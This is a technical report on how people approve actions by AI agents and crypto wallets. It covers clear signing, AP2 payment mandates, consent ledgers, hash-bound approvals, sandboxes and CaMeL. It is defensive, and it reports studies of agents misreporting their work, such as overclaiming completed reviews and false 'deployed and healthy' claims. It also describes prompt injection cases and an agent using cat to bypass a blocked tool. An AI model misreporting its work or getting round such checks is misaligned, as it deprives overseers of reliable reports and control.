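Qin and Duan report that accuracy rose from 67.9% to 84.2% with the new display. Their definition of accuracy doesn't give a right answer for the medium-risk requests, so the results for the other four requests are easier to interpret. If the two high-risk requests count as harmful and the two low-risk ones as harmless, the unsafe approval rate fell from about 35% to 14%, while the legitimate approval rate rose from about 60% to 89%. The display therefore did more than make people cautious. People took between one and seven seconds longer per request with it, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

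The exact percentages fit groups of 52 and 51 people, not two groups of 64, and one of the paper's statistical tests also gives a total of 103. The improvement on the high-risk requests is large enough that this discrepancy probably doesn't change the conclusion.

A bigger problem for a designer is that the experiment tested risk labels and summaries together. When participants described what had helped or confused them, 48 mentioned the labels and only 12 the summaries. Software can label a danger correctly only if it already recognises it, and in that case it could often block the request itself. A new kind of attack might get a green label. One participant anticipated this problem: "If it ever got something wrong, that would be worse than no explanation." The medium label may also have discouraged people from moving their own tokens, and several participants complained that it came without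 a reason.

Participants had no real money at stake, and a third of the requests were high-risk, far more than most people see. The simulator also assumed that the display was accurate. At Bybit, a summary on the same web page would have described the transfer the signers expected, not the one they were signing.

### Putting the description on the signing device

Since at least 2018, Ethereum's developers have tried to make signing requests readable. EIP-712, a standard for typed messages, replaces an undivided block of data with named fields such as "to", "value" and "operation". A wallet that supports the standard can show these fields on its own screen.

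Bybit's wallet used EIP-712, so its signers approved a typed message. The standard failed because the call they approved contained another one, to the attackers' function, encoded in its "data" field. EIP-712 has no way to indicate that a wallet should decode that field further. Long messages are a problem too. *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions*, a proposal posted on an Ethereum research forum after the theft, includes a picture of a hardware wallet prompting its user to verify the 54th field of a Safe transaction, with more fields to follow.

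ERC-7730, proposed in 2024 by the hardware wallet maker Ledger, deals with meaning as well as format. A contract's developer writes a three-part file, called a descriptor, that identifies the contract, gives public information such as the project's name, and defines how to display each function and its values. A wallet that finds the right descriptor can show text like this example from *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730*: "Send: 1,000 USDC. Receive minimum: 0.42 WETH." This is known as clear signing. Because it changes only the display, as Ledger points out, it works with existing contracts.

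The Ethereum Foundation launched clear signing as an open standard on 12 May 2026 and took over maintaining the registry where developers publish descriptors. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) explains that anyone can contribute a descriptor, independent reviewers vouch for its accuracy, and each wallet decides which reviewers to trust. Two wallets may therefore describe the same transaction differently.

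Coverage was still thin at launch. If a wallet has no descriptor for a contract, it shows the user raw data. Four Pillars counted 346 descriptors from 44 protocols on 7 May, a small fraction of the contracts in active use. Descriptors need updating whenever their contracts change, and reviewers had no dedicated reward for checking them. Trezor, another hardware wallet maker, planned full support by the end of June 2026.

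Four Pillars argues that clear signing could have stopped the Bybit theft if the hardware wallet's screen had shown that the transaction would replace the Safe wallet's program. That seems optimistic, because the attackers would not have published an honest description of their contract. But a descriptor for the Safe wallet could have produced a warning such as "Run unknown code with full control of this wallet". Signers still wouldn't have known what the code did, but anyone expecting a routine transfer would have had a very good reason to refuse.

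The text has to appear on a screen that the attacker doesn't control. A hardware wallet has its own display, so tampering with a web page doesn't change what the wallet shows. For large transactions, Trail of Bits also recommends calculating the hash of the intended transaction on a separate computer and having the signers compare it with the hash on their hardware wallets. A substituted transaction would normally have a completely different hash, which is much easier to notice than the near matches in the fingerprint experiments. But the signers need to enter the details they intended into the separate computer. If they copy the details from the compromised computer, the hashes will match even though the transaction is wrong.

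### Descriptions that the contract enforces

Clear signing still leaves a gap between a description and the code. *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions* proposes to close it by making the description part of what the user signs:

1. The application's web page asks the contract to describe the proposed transaction and adds the description to the message.
2. The wallet displays the description, and the user signs the message and the description together.
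3. The contract receives the transaction and works out the correct description again from the raw data.
4. If the user signed a different description, the signature doesn't match and the contract rejects the transaction.

A tampered web page can then display either the true description, which lets the signer refuse, or a false one, which the contract will reject.

The method requires the contract to construct the text for every transaction, which may be too expensive on Ethereum's main network, and users may have to sign twice. Only one exact wording can match the signature, so translations need extra work. In replies to the post, critics objected that a short description can leave out important effects and that a fake contract can give any description of itself. Defenders answered that the method protects people who use a trusted contract in a way they didn't intend. That aim is narrower,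 but it covers the Bybit case.

Safe's contract could accurately describe a transaction as running outside code with full control of the wallet, but it has no general way to describe what that code will do. This kind of description was a proposal in 2025, and each application would have to adopt it separately.

### Limits that a signature can't override

Bybit ordinarily used its cold wallet only to send assets to its hot wallet. Rivas and colleagues argue that a contract built for that purpose would have been safer than a general-purpose wallet. It could allow transfers of ether and tokens, show each one in readable form and leave out delegatecall. The signers then could not have approved a change to the wallet's code, however misleading their display was.

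The contract can restrict transfers further with a list of allowed recipients and a spending limit. Suppose a cold wallet holds 400,000 ether and can send at most 30,000 a day, only to the company's hot wallet. Even if the signers approve everything they see, a thief gets nothing unless the thief also controls the hot wallet. In that case, the loss on the first day is at most 7.5% of the total. Trail of Bits also suggests time locks, which delay each transfer so that staff can stop a bad one.

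These limits work only if they cover every way of using the wallet. A cap on the amount would not have stopped the transaction that gave attackers control of Bybit's wallet, because it sent zero ether. A list of allowed recipients stored in the wallet does not protect it if the wallet still permits delegatecall, because another contract's code can then erase the list.

Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service could compare transactions with the company's policies. To stop an attack like the one on Bybit, the wallet would also have to require that service's signature. Bybit's wallet let anyone submit a transaction that had enough signatures, and the attackers submitted theirs themselves, so a service that checked only the company's submissions would not have checked it.

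These restrictions make a wallet less flexible. Bybit had used delegatecall for a legitimate token transfer, and a simpler contract would have needed another way to do that. A 24-hour delay is also a nuisance when an exchange urgently needs money for withdrawals. The restrictions are usually still worthwhile for a company's main reserve, because staff can keep a smaller amount in a more flexible wallet. Similarly, if an agent buys office supplies, giving it an account with £500 protects the company better than asking someone to approve every purchase from an account with £500,000.

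### Binding a payment to its amount and payee

European bank payments involve a much smaller range of actions than smart contracts do. The European Union's second Payment Services Directive and its technical standards require strong authentication for an online payment to be tied to a specific amount and payee. The customer must see both, and if either changes afterwards, the authentication code stops working. The bank must also protect the displayed information against tampering.

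A designer who copies the European approach has to secure the display as carefully as the code. At Bybit, the signatures were correctly bound to every field of the message, but the signers' display hadn't shown them that message.

The code is bound to little besides the amount and payee. If an agent takes an account number from a forged invoice, the customer may approve the right amount to what looks like the right company, and the code will be valid. Checking against a list of known account numbers protects better against that. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the specified payees, so the binding alone wouldn't reveal that someone had moved money from one listed payee to another. An agent that pays 60 suppliers at once should therefore show the individual amounts, or at least the ones that differ from the invoices.

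The EU is replacing these rules. In April 2026 member states' ambassadors approved a deal that includes a new Payment Services Regulation, which harmonises the rules on strong authentication, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The Council of the EU adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October. Berryman explained in *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) on 2 November that the text was not yet law and Parliament still had to vote on it. Designers should therefore build for the existing directive and track the new regulation.

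### Mandates for agents that shop

The European rules assume that a person is there to approve each payment. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, also covers purchases made while the user is away. It relies on mandates, signed records of what the user has authorised. The merchant receives a Checkout Mandate for the goods, and the companies that handle the payment receive a Payment Mandate for the money.

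When the user is present, the process resembles an ordinary online purchase. The merchant signs a checkout with the exact items and price, the user sees and approves it, and both mandates contain a hash of that checkout. If the agent later substitutes a different basket, the hash won't match.

When the user is absent, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the approval in two. Suppose somebody wants two tickets for a concert that goes on sale tomorrow morning:

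1. The agent drafts "open" mandates with the user's conditions, such as two tickets for this concert, at most $200 in total, from this card, before noon tomorrow.
2. A separate screen, which the protocol calls a Trusted Surface, shows the conditions to the user and obtains a signature. No language model may operate this screen.
3. The next morning the agent finds two tickets for $180, and the merchant signs a checkout for them.
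4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that exact purchase with its own key and sends them along with the user's open ones.
5. The merchant checks the goods against the user's conditions, and the company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment. Both must use ordinary deterministic code. If the tickets cost $240, they refuse.

This solves several of the problems in the Bybit case because the display is separate from the agent, the conditions are in terms the user can understand, and other companies enforce them. The protocol also recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task.

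But the user's approval now covers a range of purchases, and the agent drafts the range. An agent manipulated by a prompt injection could propose a limit of $2,000 instead of $200, and the only protection at that point is a user who notices the extra zero. The conditions can also omit things that matter to the user. In the example, two seats behind a pillar for $199 would pass every check. The signed records help in a dispute because they show what the user agreed to, but they can't show whether the user understood it.

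The rule against using one open mandate for several purchases also has a weakness, because it relies on the agent not to present a mandate again unless the earlier attempt was rejected, even though AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. The company that supplies the payment credential should therefore keep its own record of mandates that have already been used for a purchase.

An open mandate also seems hard to reconcile with European authentication rules if it names a budget instead of an amount, or lets the agent choose the merchant. A closed mandate has the exact figures, but the agent signs it when the user is absent. A company selling such a service in Europe would need legal advice on whether the user's earlier approval is enough. A more cautious design lets the agent fill the basket and has the user authenticate the final amount and payee.

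These standards were still unsettled in late 2026. Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. The group announced in April that it would also draw on Verifiable Intent, a related contribution from Mastercard (FIDO Alliance, 2026). In July the software company Lumar described adoption of AP2 as "early pilots". EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, was working on a separate framework. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would give the companies involved in a card payment access to information about what the consumer had authorised the agent to do. Without that information, a bank can see a $180 card payment to a ticket seller but can't tell whether anyone asked for the tickets.

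## What to show the person who approves

In the earlier example, an agent asks to email report.csv to an outside auditor. The request looks routine, but the file contains raw invoice rows, and the user said to send summary totals only. A reviewer who sees only the request can't tell that it goes against the user's instructions, much as a bank that sees only a card payment can't tell what the customer asked for.

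Hossain and colleagues, who devised this example, also built a display for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, and published a test of it in November 2026. A reviewer can spot a local violation from the call alone, but spotting a cumulative one requires connecting the call to earlier steps, which the ledger does for them.

### Tracing a file's ancestry

The ledger depends on a record that the agent can't edit. A recorder captures each tool call as it runs, with its real arguments and effects, and a monitor uses that record as follows:

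1. When the agent writes a file, the monitor links it to the files and data the agent used as inputs.
2. The new file inherits the ancestors of all its inputs. If the agent used invoices.xlsx and vendor-note.txt to write report.csv, the ancestry of report.csv includes both files and everything they came from.
3. Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor works out the combined effect. Here, the auditor would receive a file that descends from raw invoice rows.
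4. The monitor looks for gaps in the record and returns "unknown" if it finds one that matters. Otherwise it compares the effect with the user's instructions and returns "violation" or "allowed".

Inheriting every ancestor is deliberately cautious, since an agent may read a file and use nothing from it. But the monitor can't decide the invoice case from ancestry alone, because a file that contains only totals also descends from the raw rows the agent added up. The monitor therefore also has to check how the agent derived the file. Hossain and colleagues don't guarantee that this works for unfamiliar tools, unrecorded side effects or ambiguous instructions.

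This approach spares users from having to classify their data. Some earlier proposals asked them to label sources as trusted or untrusted, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that none of 21 production systems had this feature, and attributes its absence to a mismatch with how people think about their data.

### Four principles for the display

The ledger begins by quoting the user's restriction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it. It then shows the exact action, taking the tool, file and recipient from the recorder and not from the agent's paraphrase. (If an argument is encoded, or the action is a raw payment call, the harness has to decode it first.)

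The ledger shows the combined effect just above the buttons. In the invoice example, the reviewer reads there that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that the auditor would receive it. Each claim links to the recorded steps that support it, and the display marks any gaps in the evidence. Without those links, the reviewer would have to trust the ledger's summary just as they would otherwise have to trust the agent's.

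The reviewer has to compare the email's effect with the restriction to decide whether it is a violation, because the ledger doesn't include a verdict. This takes a few seconds when both are on the same screen. Hossain and colleagues left the verdict out partly to keep their experiment fair, so their results don't show whether adding one would help.

### More facts or a better arrangement

The 80 participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each saw one of four displays and answered 12 prompts, six of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions.

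| What the display showed | Harmful approved | Harmless approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57% | 16.3 seconds |
| Description and exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 68% | 23.4 seconds |
| Arguments, the user's restriction and a log of every step | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 77% | 38.6 seconds |
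| Ledger, with the same facts as the log | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 82% | 33.2 seconds |

Volunteers who saw the full log approved 27 fewer harmful actions than those who saw the short description. This drop of 22.5 percentage points would be hard to explain by chance, and it came from giving people more facts. The ledger arranged the log's facts around the action's effect without adding any, and volunteers who saw it approved ten fewer harmful actions than those who saw the log.

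The evidence that the arrangement itself reduced unsafe approvals is much weaker. After adjusting for differences among participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate a reduction of 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The arrangement may therefore have helped a great deal or not at all. The evidence that it saved time is a little stronger, since the estimated saving is about five seconds per decision and the interval just excludes zero. A designer with a limited budget should add the missing facts to the screen before working on their layout.

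More facts also made the job harder. On a standard workload questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, the average rose from 27 with the short description to 43 with the ledger. People also refused more harmless actions, which matters more when harmful proposals are rarer than in the study, where they made up half the prompts. If one proposal in 1,000 were harmful and people behaved as they did in the experiment, switching from the short description to the ledger would stop about three more harmful actions and block about 580 more harmless ones per 10,000 proposals. That could be worthwhile for emails to outsiders, but clearly not for every file edit.

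When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved seven of 30 harmful actions with the ledger and the same number with the log. The length of the workflow alone wasn't the problem, because in 12-step workflows they approved 13 of 60 harmful actions with the ledger and 20 of 60 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain how data passed through several files, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account. The result for chained violations rests on only 30 decisions per display, so it is a reason to test such cases separately but doesn't prove that the ledger fails on them.

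### When the monitor misses the connection

The volunteers saw statements that were always correct. In a real product, the monitor has to find the connections itself, so the researchers tested it separately on 120 violations and 120 harmless actions.

The monitor flagged 107 of the 120 violations (89.2%), returned "unknown" for six and missed seven. It raised five false alarms on the harmless actions and returned "unknown" for two more. Like people, it found cumulative violations harder to catch, flagging 69 of 80, compared with 38 of 40 local ones.

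When the researchers removed the links between files, the monitor caught only 48 of the 80 cumulative violations. When they removed its memory of earlier steps, it caught 16. When they removed the comparison with the user's instructions, it caught 30 and raised three times as many false alarms, so a general warning about sensitive data is a poor substitute for those instructions.

Incomplete records would probably cause the most trouble in practice. With some events missing, the monitor caught 51 of the 80, and blocking every "unknown" action reduced the share of harmless tasks agents completed to 76.7%. Many agents use outside services that don't report everything they do, so designers should expect gaps in the records.

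Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block actions without consulting anyone. They tested two small open-weight models, with 120 malicious runs each. Harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other, while each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. The cases differed from those in the user study, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the results raise the question of why a person should review a violation that the monitor has already established. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the "unknown" cases instead, with a note of what evidence is missing.

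These tests used scripted variations on 24 attack templates and assumed that nobody had tampered with the recorder. When the researchers tried attacks adapted to the monitor, it caught 60 of the 80 cumulative violations. The ledger is still a prototype. Michael and Roesner compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in transparency and user control, particularly between academic proposals and commercial products.

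### Faster checking, more confidence, the same number of errors

A clearer display can make people more confident without making them more accurate. The best evidence comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (February 2026), which reports three studies of people checking work by Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. They mostly judged finished work rather than proposed actions, but people approving an action also have to work out what the agent has already done.

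In the first study, people used the prototype's ordinary log of steps and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer. Others complained that the log was long and repetitive.

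The second study compared three kinds of summary. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a written account linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's approach made sense. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." But an agent can follow a reasonable process and still misread a price, and a flowchart of its steps doesn't show that mistake.

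In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the log and compared it with the log alone. Participants made 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the linked checklist and 35 with the log alone, which isn't a meaningful difference. The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers that someone had rejected with the log alone.

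People who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display instead of 271, though with so few participants this could be chance. People who missed an error were more confident in the answer with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The effect sizes were −0.65 standard deviations for time and 0.85 for confidence, and the interval for the confidence effect only just excludes zero.

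The checklist's green check marks may explain some of that confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's log, so a requirement that the log wrongly listed as complete also got a check mark, which made the agent's mistake more convincing.

Confidence matched accuracy slightly better among people who used the ledger, which takes its facts from a recorder, than among people who had the log. The source of the facts could explain the different results, but the studies also had different tasks and few participants. Nobody has yet tested what people do when the ledger is wrong, which Hossain and colleagues call a necessary next study.

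### Why the agent's own summary is weak evidence

Agents often describe their own work incorrectly, even though they write fluently and can state their goals. Asking the agent is still the easiest way to get an explanation of an action.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares 435 reports that agents gave to real developers with records of the work. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence. The paper also examines 339 claims that agents retracted after a user objected, and 69% of those overstated the agent's success.

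An agent's false claims are hard to spot because they often come with real evidence. In one case, an agent sent out a fix and reported that the live system was "deployed and healthy". The system had passed a health check, but it was still running the old version. A reviewer who asked for proof would have received a real test result for the old version.

Agents also leave things out. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those runs, it claimed to have read everything or failed to disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

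The researchers chose demanding tasks, so these rates don't apply to everyday work. But a more capable model may not solve the problem. In a follow-up with six Claude and GPT models, the more capable ones were no more likely to report that a review was incomplete.

Even an accurate report covers very little of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 coding sessions, in which agents typically made 59 tool calls and then wrote a report containing four claims. The reports mentioned about one action in 11. Some omission is inevitable, since a complete report would be as long as the log. More worryingly, when agents departed from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than what they had done. Such a report will reassure a reviewer who has already read the plan, because it looks familiar. Yang and colleagues drew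 on the same collection of sessions, so the two studies aren't independent evidence about agents in general.

All three studies looked at reports that agents write after working. An approval prompt describes an action that hasn't happened yet, and the harness already has the exact call, so it can generate the description itself. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested how much this helps, using 15 language models as automated reviewers. The models refused 30% of harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw a card that software had generated from the actual call. In one example, the agent described an email accurately except that it left out an additional recipient. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the description and refused it when they saw the card.

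The card also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless requests, compared with none when they saw the description. Most of those refusals occurred because the test messages contained placeholder text, which the models treated as suspicious. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. The experiment included no human reviewers, who might skip the line with the additional recipient.

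A designer still has to decide whether to show the agent's explanation, which may be the only place where the reviewer can learn why the agent wants to do something. Including it made almost no difference to the 15 models. But Kodathala and colleagues also simulated a reviewer who believes whatever the agent writes, and for that reviewer the accurate card gave no additional protection. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time with the explanation on the card and 5% without it. Real people probably fall somewhere between the models and this simulated reviewer. Until someone tests this with people, the explanation belongs below the facts, labeled as the agent's own unverified account.

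### Tying an approval to one exact action

An accurate display is useless if the harness then runs something else. To prevent this, the harness can tie each approval to the call that the reviewer saw:

1. The harness writes the call in a standard form, including the tool and every argument, and calculates its hash.
2. It generates the approval prompt from the same stored call.
3. When the reviewer approves, it saves the approval with the hash and an expiry time, and marks it as valid for one use.
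4. Before running anything, it calculates the hash again. If the hash has changed, the approval lapses and the agent has to ask again.

Changing one letter of the recipient's address changes the hash, so the call needs a new approval. This applies even when the agent is only correcting a typo, because the harness can't distinguish a corrected address from an attacker's. If agents often revise their calls, strict matching will produce more prompts. Highlighting what has changed since the previous approval makes those prompts quicker to answer.

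Under *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, part of the European payment rules, a customer's authentication code depends on the amount and payee. The European Banking Authority notes that the rules don't specify how to identify the payee, and gives the international account number as one option. An agent's designer also has to choose how to identify a recipient. An account number or full email address is safer than a display name, because two recipients can have the same name.

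Many tools for building agents don't ensure that the action a person approves is the action that runs. Kodathala and colleagues tested eight approval mechanisms and found that three tied the approval fully to the action, one did so partly, and four allowed the action to change after approval. They tested the mechanisms as documented, and a careful developer can add the missing checks.

Matching the arguments isn't always enough. The command `python3 setup.py` has the same hash before and after somebody rewrites setup.py. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reviews 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval remained valid after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of a script. The harness should therefore include the script's contents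 in the hash, or check that they haven't changed.

The user may also withdraw an approval while the agent is still working. Santos-Grueiro argues that the system should recheck everything at the moment the action takes effect, and that all the evidence must belong to the same approval. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket, and then someone edits the ticket, creating version 8. The manager approves the change for version 8 but then withdraws that approval, leaving the one for version 7 on file. A program that checks each condition separately might find an active approval for version 7 and a matching version number in the withdrawn approval, and make the change even though no active approval covers version 8.

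In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, coding agents fixed bugs and prepared to publish the results, but their permission to publish to the live system disappeared without notice. A service that didn't recheck the approval still published all 12 changes, while one that did recheck it published none. In 11 of the 12 cases, the agent then published to a separate test system, which the instructions had named as a fallback and which it still had permission to use.

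## Limits and standing rules that replace prompts

A designer can also decide in advance what an agent may do, so that nobody has to judge each action as it comes up. Such limits are often the only protection against an action that a reviewer can't check. For example, if commands run by the agent have no access to the user's SSH keys, a malicious `cargo build` can't steal them.

| Limit | Uncheckable actions it settles | What it leaves |
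|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Unread scripts and builds that would read keys or contact outside servers | Damage to files inside the sandbox, and work that has to leave it, such as a git push |
| Narrow permissions | Granting a cloud role or altering a database, if the task doesn't require it | Misuse of the powers the task does require |
| Flat prohibition | Commands that are never acceptable, whatever their arguments | Actions that are acceptable only sometimes |
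| Reversible execution | Bulk deletes, database migrations and large file edits | Emails, payments and leaks |
| Data-flow rules | Sending a file that the agent assembled from confidential sources | Harmful content from a source the user told the agent to trust |

### Sandboxes and narrow permissions

Most of a coding agent's work can stay inside a sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex agents at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without approval. Under manual approval, the other 720 would have interrupted someone.

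The script check-deps.py, which read a project's passwords and tried to send them out, would fail in a sandbox that hides the password file and blocks the network. Nobody would have to open the script. But a script in the sandbox can still delete the project, or plant code that does damage when a programmer later runs the project outside the sandbox. Reviewers still get prompts for actions that have to leave the sandbox, so they see fewer prompts, but the ones they see are harder to evaluate.

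Sandbox settings are easy to misread. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) reports that a list of allowed internet domains in Claude Code blocks other domains only if the developer also turns on a stricter setting. A designer should test the sandbox by having the agent try to reach a forbidden address.

Narrow permissions, such as short-lived credentials, limit which operations the agent can perform. Knowing which permissions a task needs is hard, and *Aletheia* (2026) describes a way to find out for the instructions that a code project gives to agents. A language model translates each instruction into separate permissions, such as reading one archive, running a file-copying program and connecting to one server. The system then removes the permissions one at a time in a sandbox to test whether each is necessary. The result depends on which tasks the designer tries, because a permission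 used only for the year-end report will look unnecessary if that report isn't tested.

### Flat prohibitions

A rule that always refuses an action works even when the user has turned prompts off. In Claude Code, deny rules block matching actions in every mode, according to Anthropic's documentation. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. A rule that denies every `aws` command therefore also blocks `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files, even if another rule allows it. Because a deny rule can't have exceptions, it suits actions that are never acceptable.

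Many written prohibitions have nothing enforcing them. Yan examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files, which contain plain-language instructions for Claude Code, and identified 870 security rules. Only about 4% to 16% matched a built-in control, depending on how closely the control had to fit the rule. For example, the software can recognise and block the command in "Never run npm publish", but to enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", the team has to add a scanner that checks each change for secrets. The person writing the file can't tell from it which rules the software will enforce. Yan's method found about two thirds of the security rules in the files, so the percentages apply only to those.

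Blocking one command may also leave other ways to get the same result, as when an agent used `cat` to open a file that its file-reading tool would not open. Withholding the publishing credential is a safer way to stop an agent from publishing packages than trying to block every command that publishes them.

### Making mistakes reversible

Many actions that people cannot evaluate would need no approval if someone could easily undo them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies actions by whether they can be reversed exactly, and a designer can determine this for each tool before the agent starts.

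Version control can often undo file edits. Claude Code has a mode that lets the agent edit project files without asking, so the programmer can review the diff afterwards. The same mode allows `rm` inside the project, and version control can't restore a file that was never committed, so the harness should take its own snapshots. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that does this around every model call and tool call, and can return the project's files to an earlier state.

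Some changes destroy the information needed to reverse them, so that information has to be saved first. *CoAgent* (2026) builds each tool in three parts. In a tool that deletes a database, the first part saves the database's structure and contents, the second deletes it, and the third can restore it from the saved copy. Tools that send emails or make payments have no third part, so the system marks them as unrecoverable.

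The harness can delay such actions even though it can't reverse them. The simplest way is to have the agent write a draft that a person sends. *Cordon* (Chen and Dong, 2026) describes a system that stages the whole task instead. The system makes the agent's reversible changes on a copy, holds its outgoing actions in an outbox, and checks the combined result before releasing anything. The email with the raw invoice rows would still be in the outbox when the system checked where the attachment came from. Staging doesn't suit a task in which the agent has to read the reply to one email before writing the next.

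*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to reverse actions, and even fewer included a way to reverse effects on outside systems. *Parallax* (2026) recommends saving the system's state before every destructive action and requiring human approval for actions on outside systems that nobody can reverse.

### A bulk delete without a prompt

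The earlier request to delete log files older than 30 days was uncheckable because the reviewer couldn't see which files it covered. The designer can replace the deletion with a move:

1. The harness gives the agent a tool that moves files to a recoverable store, and no tool that deletes them permanently.
2. When the agent calls the tool, the harness runs the filter once and saves the list of matches, say 12,000 files totalling 40 gigabytes. Files that appear later aren't on the list.
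3. The harness moves those files to a store that the agent can't change, and records each file's original location and access settings.
4. It tells the user: "Moved 12,000 log files (40 GB). You can restore them until 4 January."
5. After 30 days, a scheduled job that the agent can't control deletes whatever remains.

When permanent deletion is delayed, nobody has to judge the filter that selected the files. If the only copy of an audit record was among them, someone can restore it before the delay ends. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month, the delay costs 80 cents.

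The move can still do harm. A program that reads one of the files will fail immediately, so the harness might skip files that another program has opened recently. Thirty days is also too short for records that people look at once a year. Sometimes the purpose is to destroy the data, as when a customer asks a company to erase their records. Permanent deletion then needs a separate request that lists exactly what will be deleted.

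### Controlling where data may go

Nobody can undo a leak, so preventing one requires control over where data goes. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, does this by separating the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no emails, files or web pages, and writes a short program made up of tool calls.
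2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program needs, such as an email address.
3. The software that runs the program labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

Instructions hidden in a vendor's note can change a value, such as the address, but they can't add a step to the program.

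The rule for combining labels is cautious. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain that if A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read anything that draws on both. In the invoice example, this rule would keep the raw rows from the auditor, and also the summary totals unless someone authorised their release. Kolluri and colleagues leave such releases to a person because the decision depends so much on the situation.

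*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) reports the most recent test, which used five models in systems where a lead agent delegates work to other agents. CaMeL reduced the average success rate of prompt injection from 12.9% to 0.2%. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for most of that improvement. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. These low rates don't show that newer models are safe without CaMeL, because the benchmark's attacks were fixed. In large-scale tests, attackers who adapt to a model have had some success against every leading model.

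CaMeL lowered agents' completion rate on a separate set of professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. All the attacks that still worked passed from one agent to another. The lead agent copied text from a web page into its instructions to a second agent, which treated the text as a request from its user. When Peters-Gill and colleagues made agents send such text through a separate channel, no attack succeeded, but the completion rate fell another 3.2 points.

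Those tests left out the policies in step 4, which can reduce task completion much more. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two models. Without the policies, the agents completed 67% and 71% of the tasks when nobody was attacking them. With the policies on, no attack succeeded in the runs that finished, but both agents completed only 37.5% of the tasks. They also found mistakes in CaMeL's labelling. For example, when an untrusted value was inserted into a longer text, the software treated it as trusted.

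Their own system lets the planning model mark particular untrusted data as acceptable before seeing any of it. The system completed 65% to 75% of the tasks, depending on the model, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A rule about sources can't separate the real instructions from the fake ones, because the user authorised the agent to act on that file.

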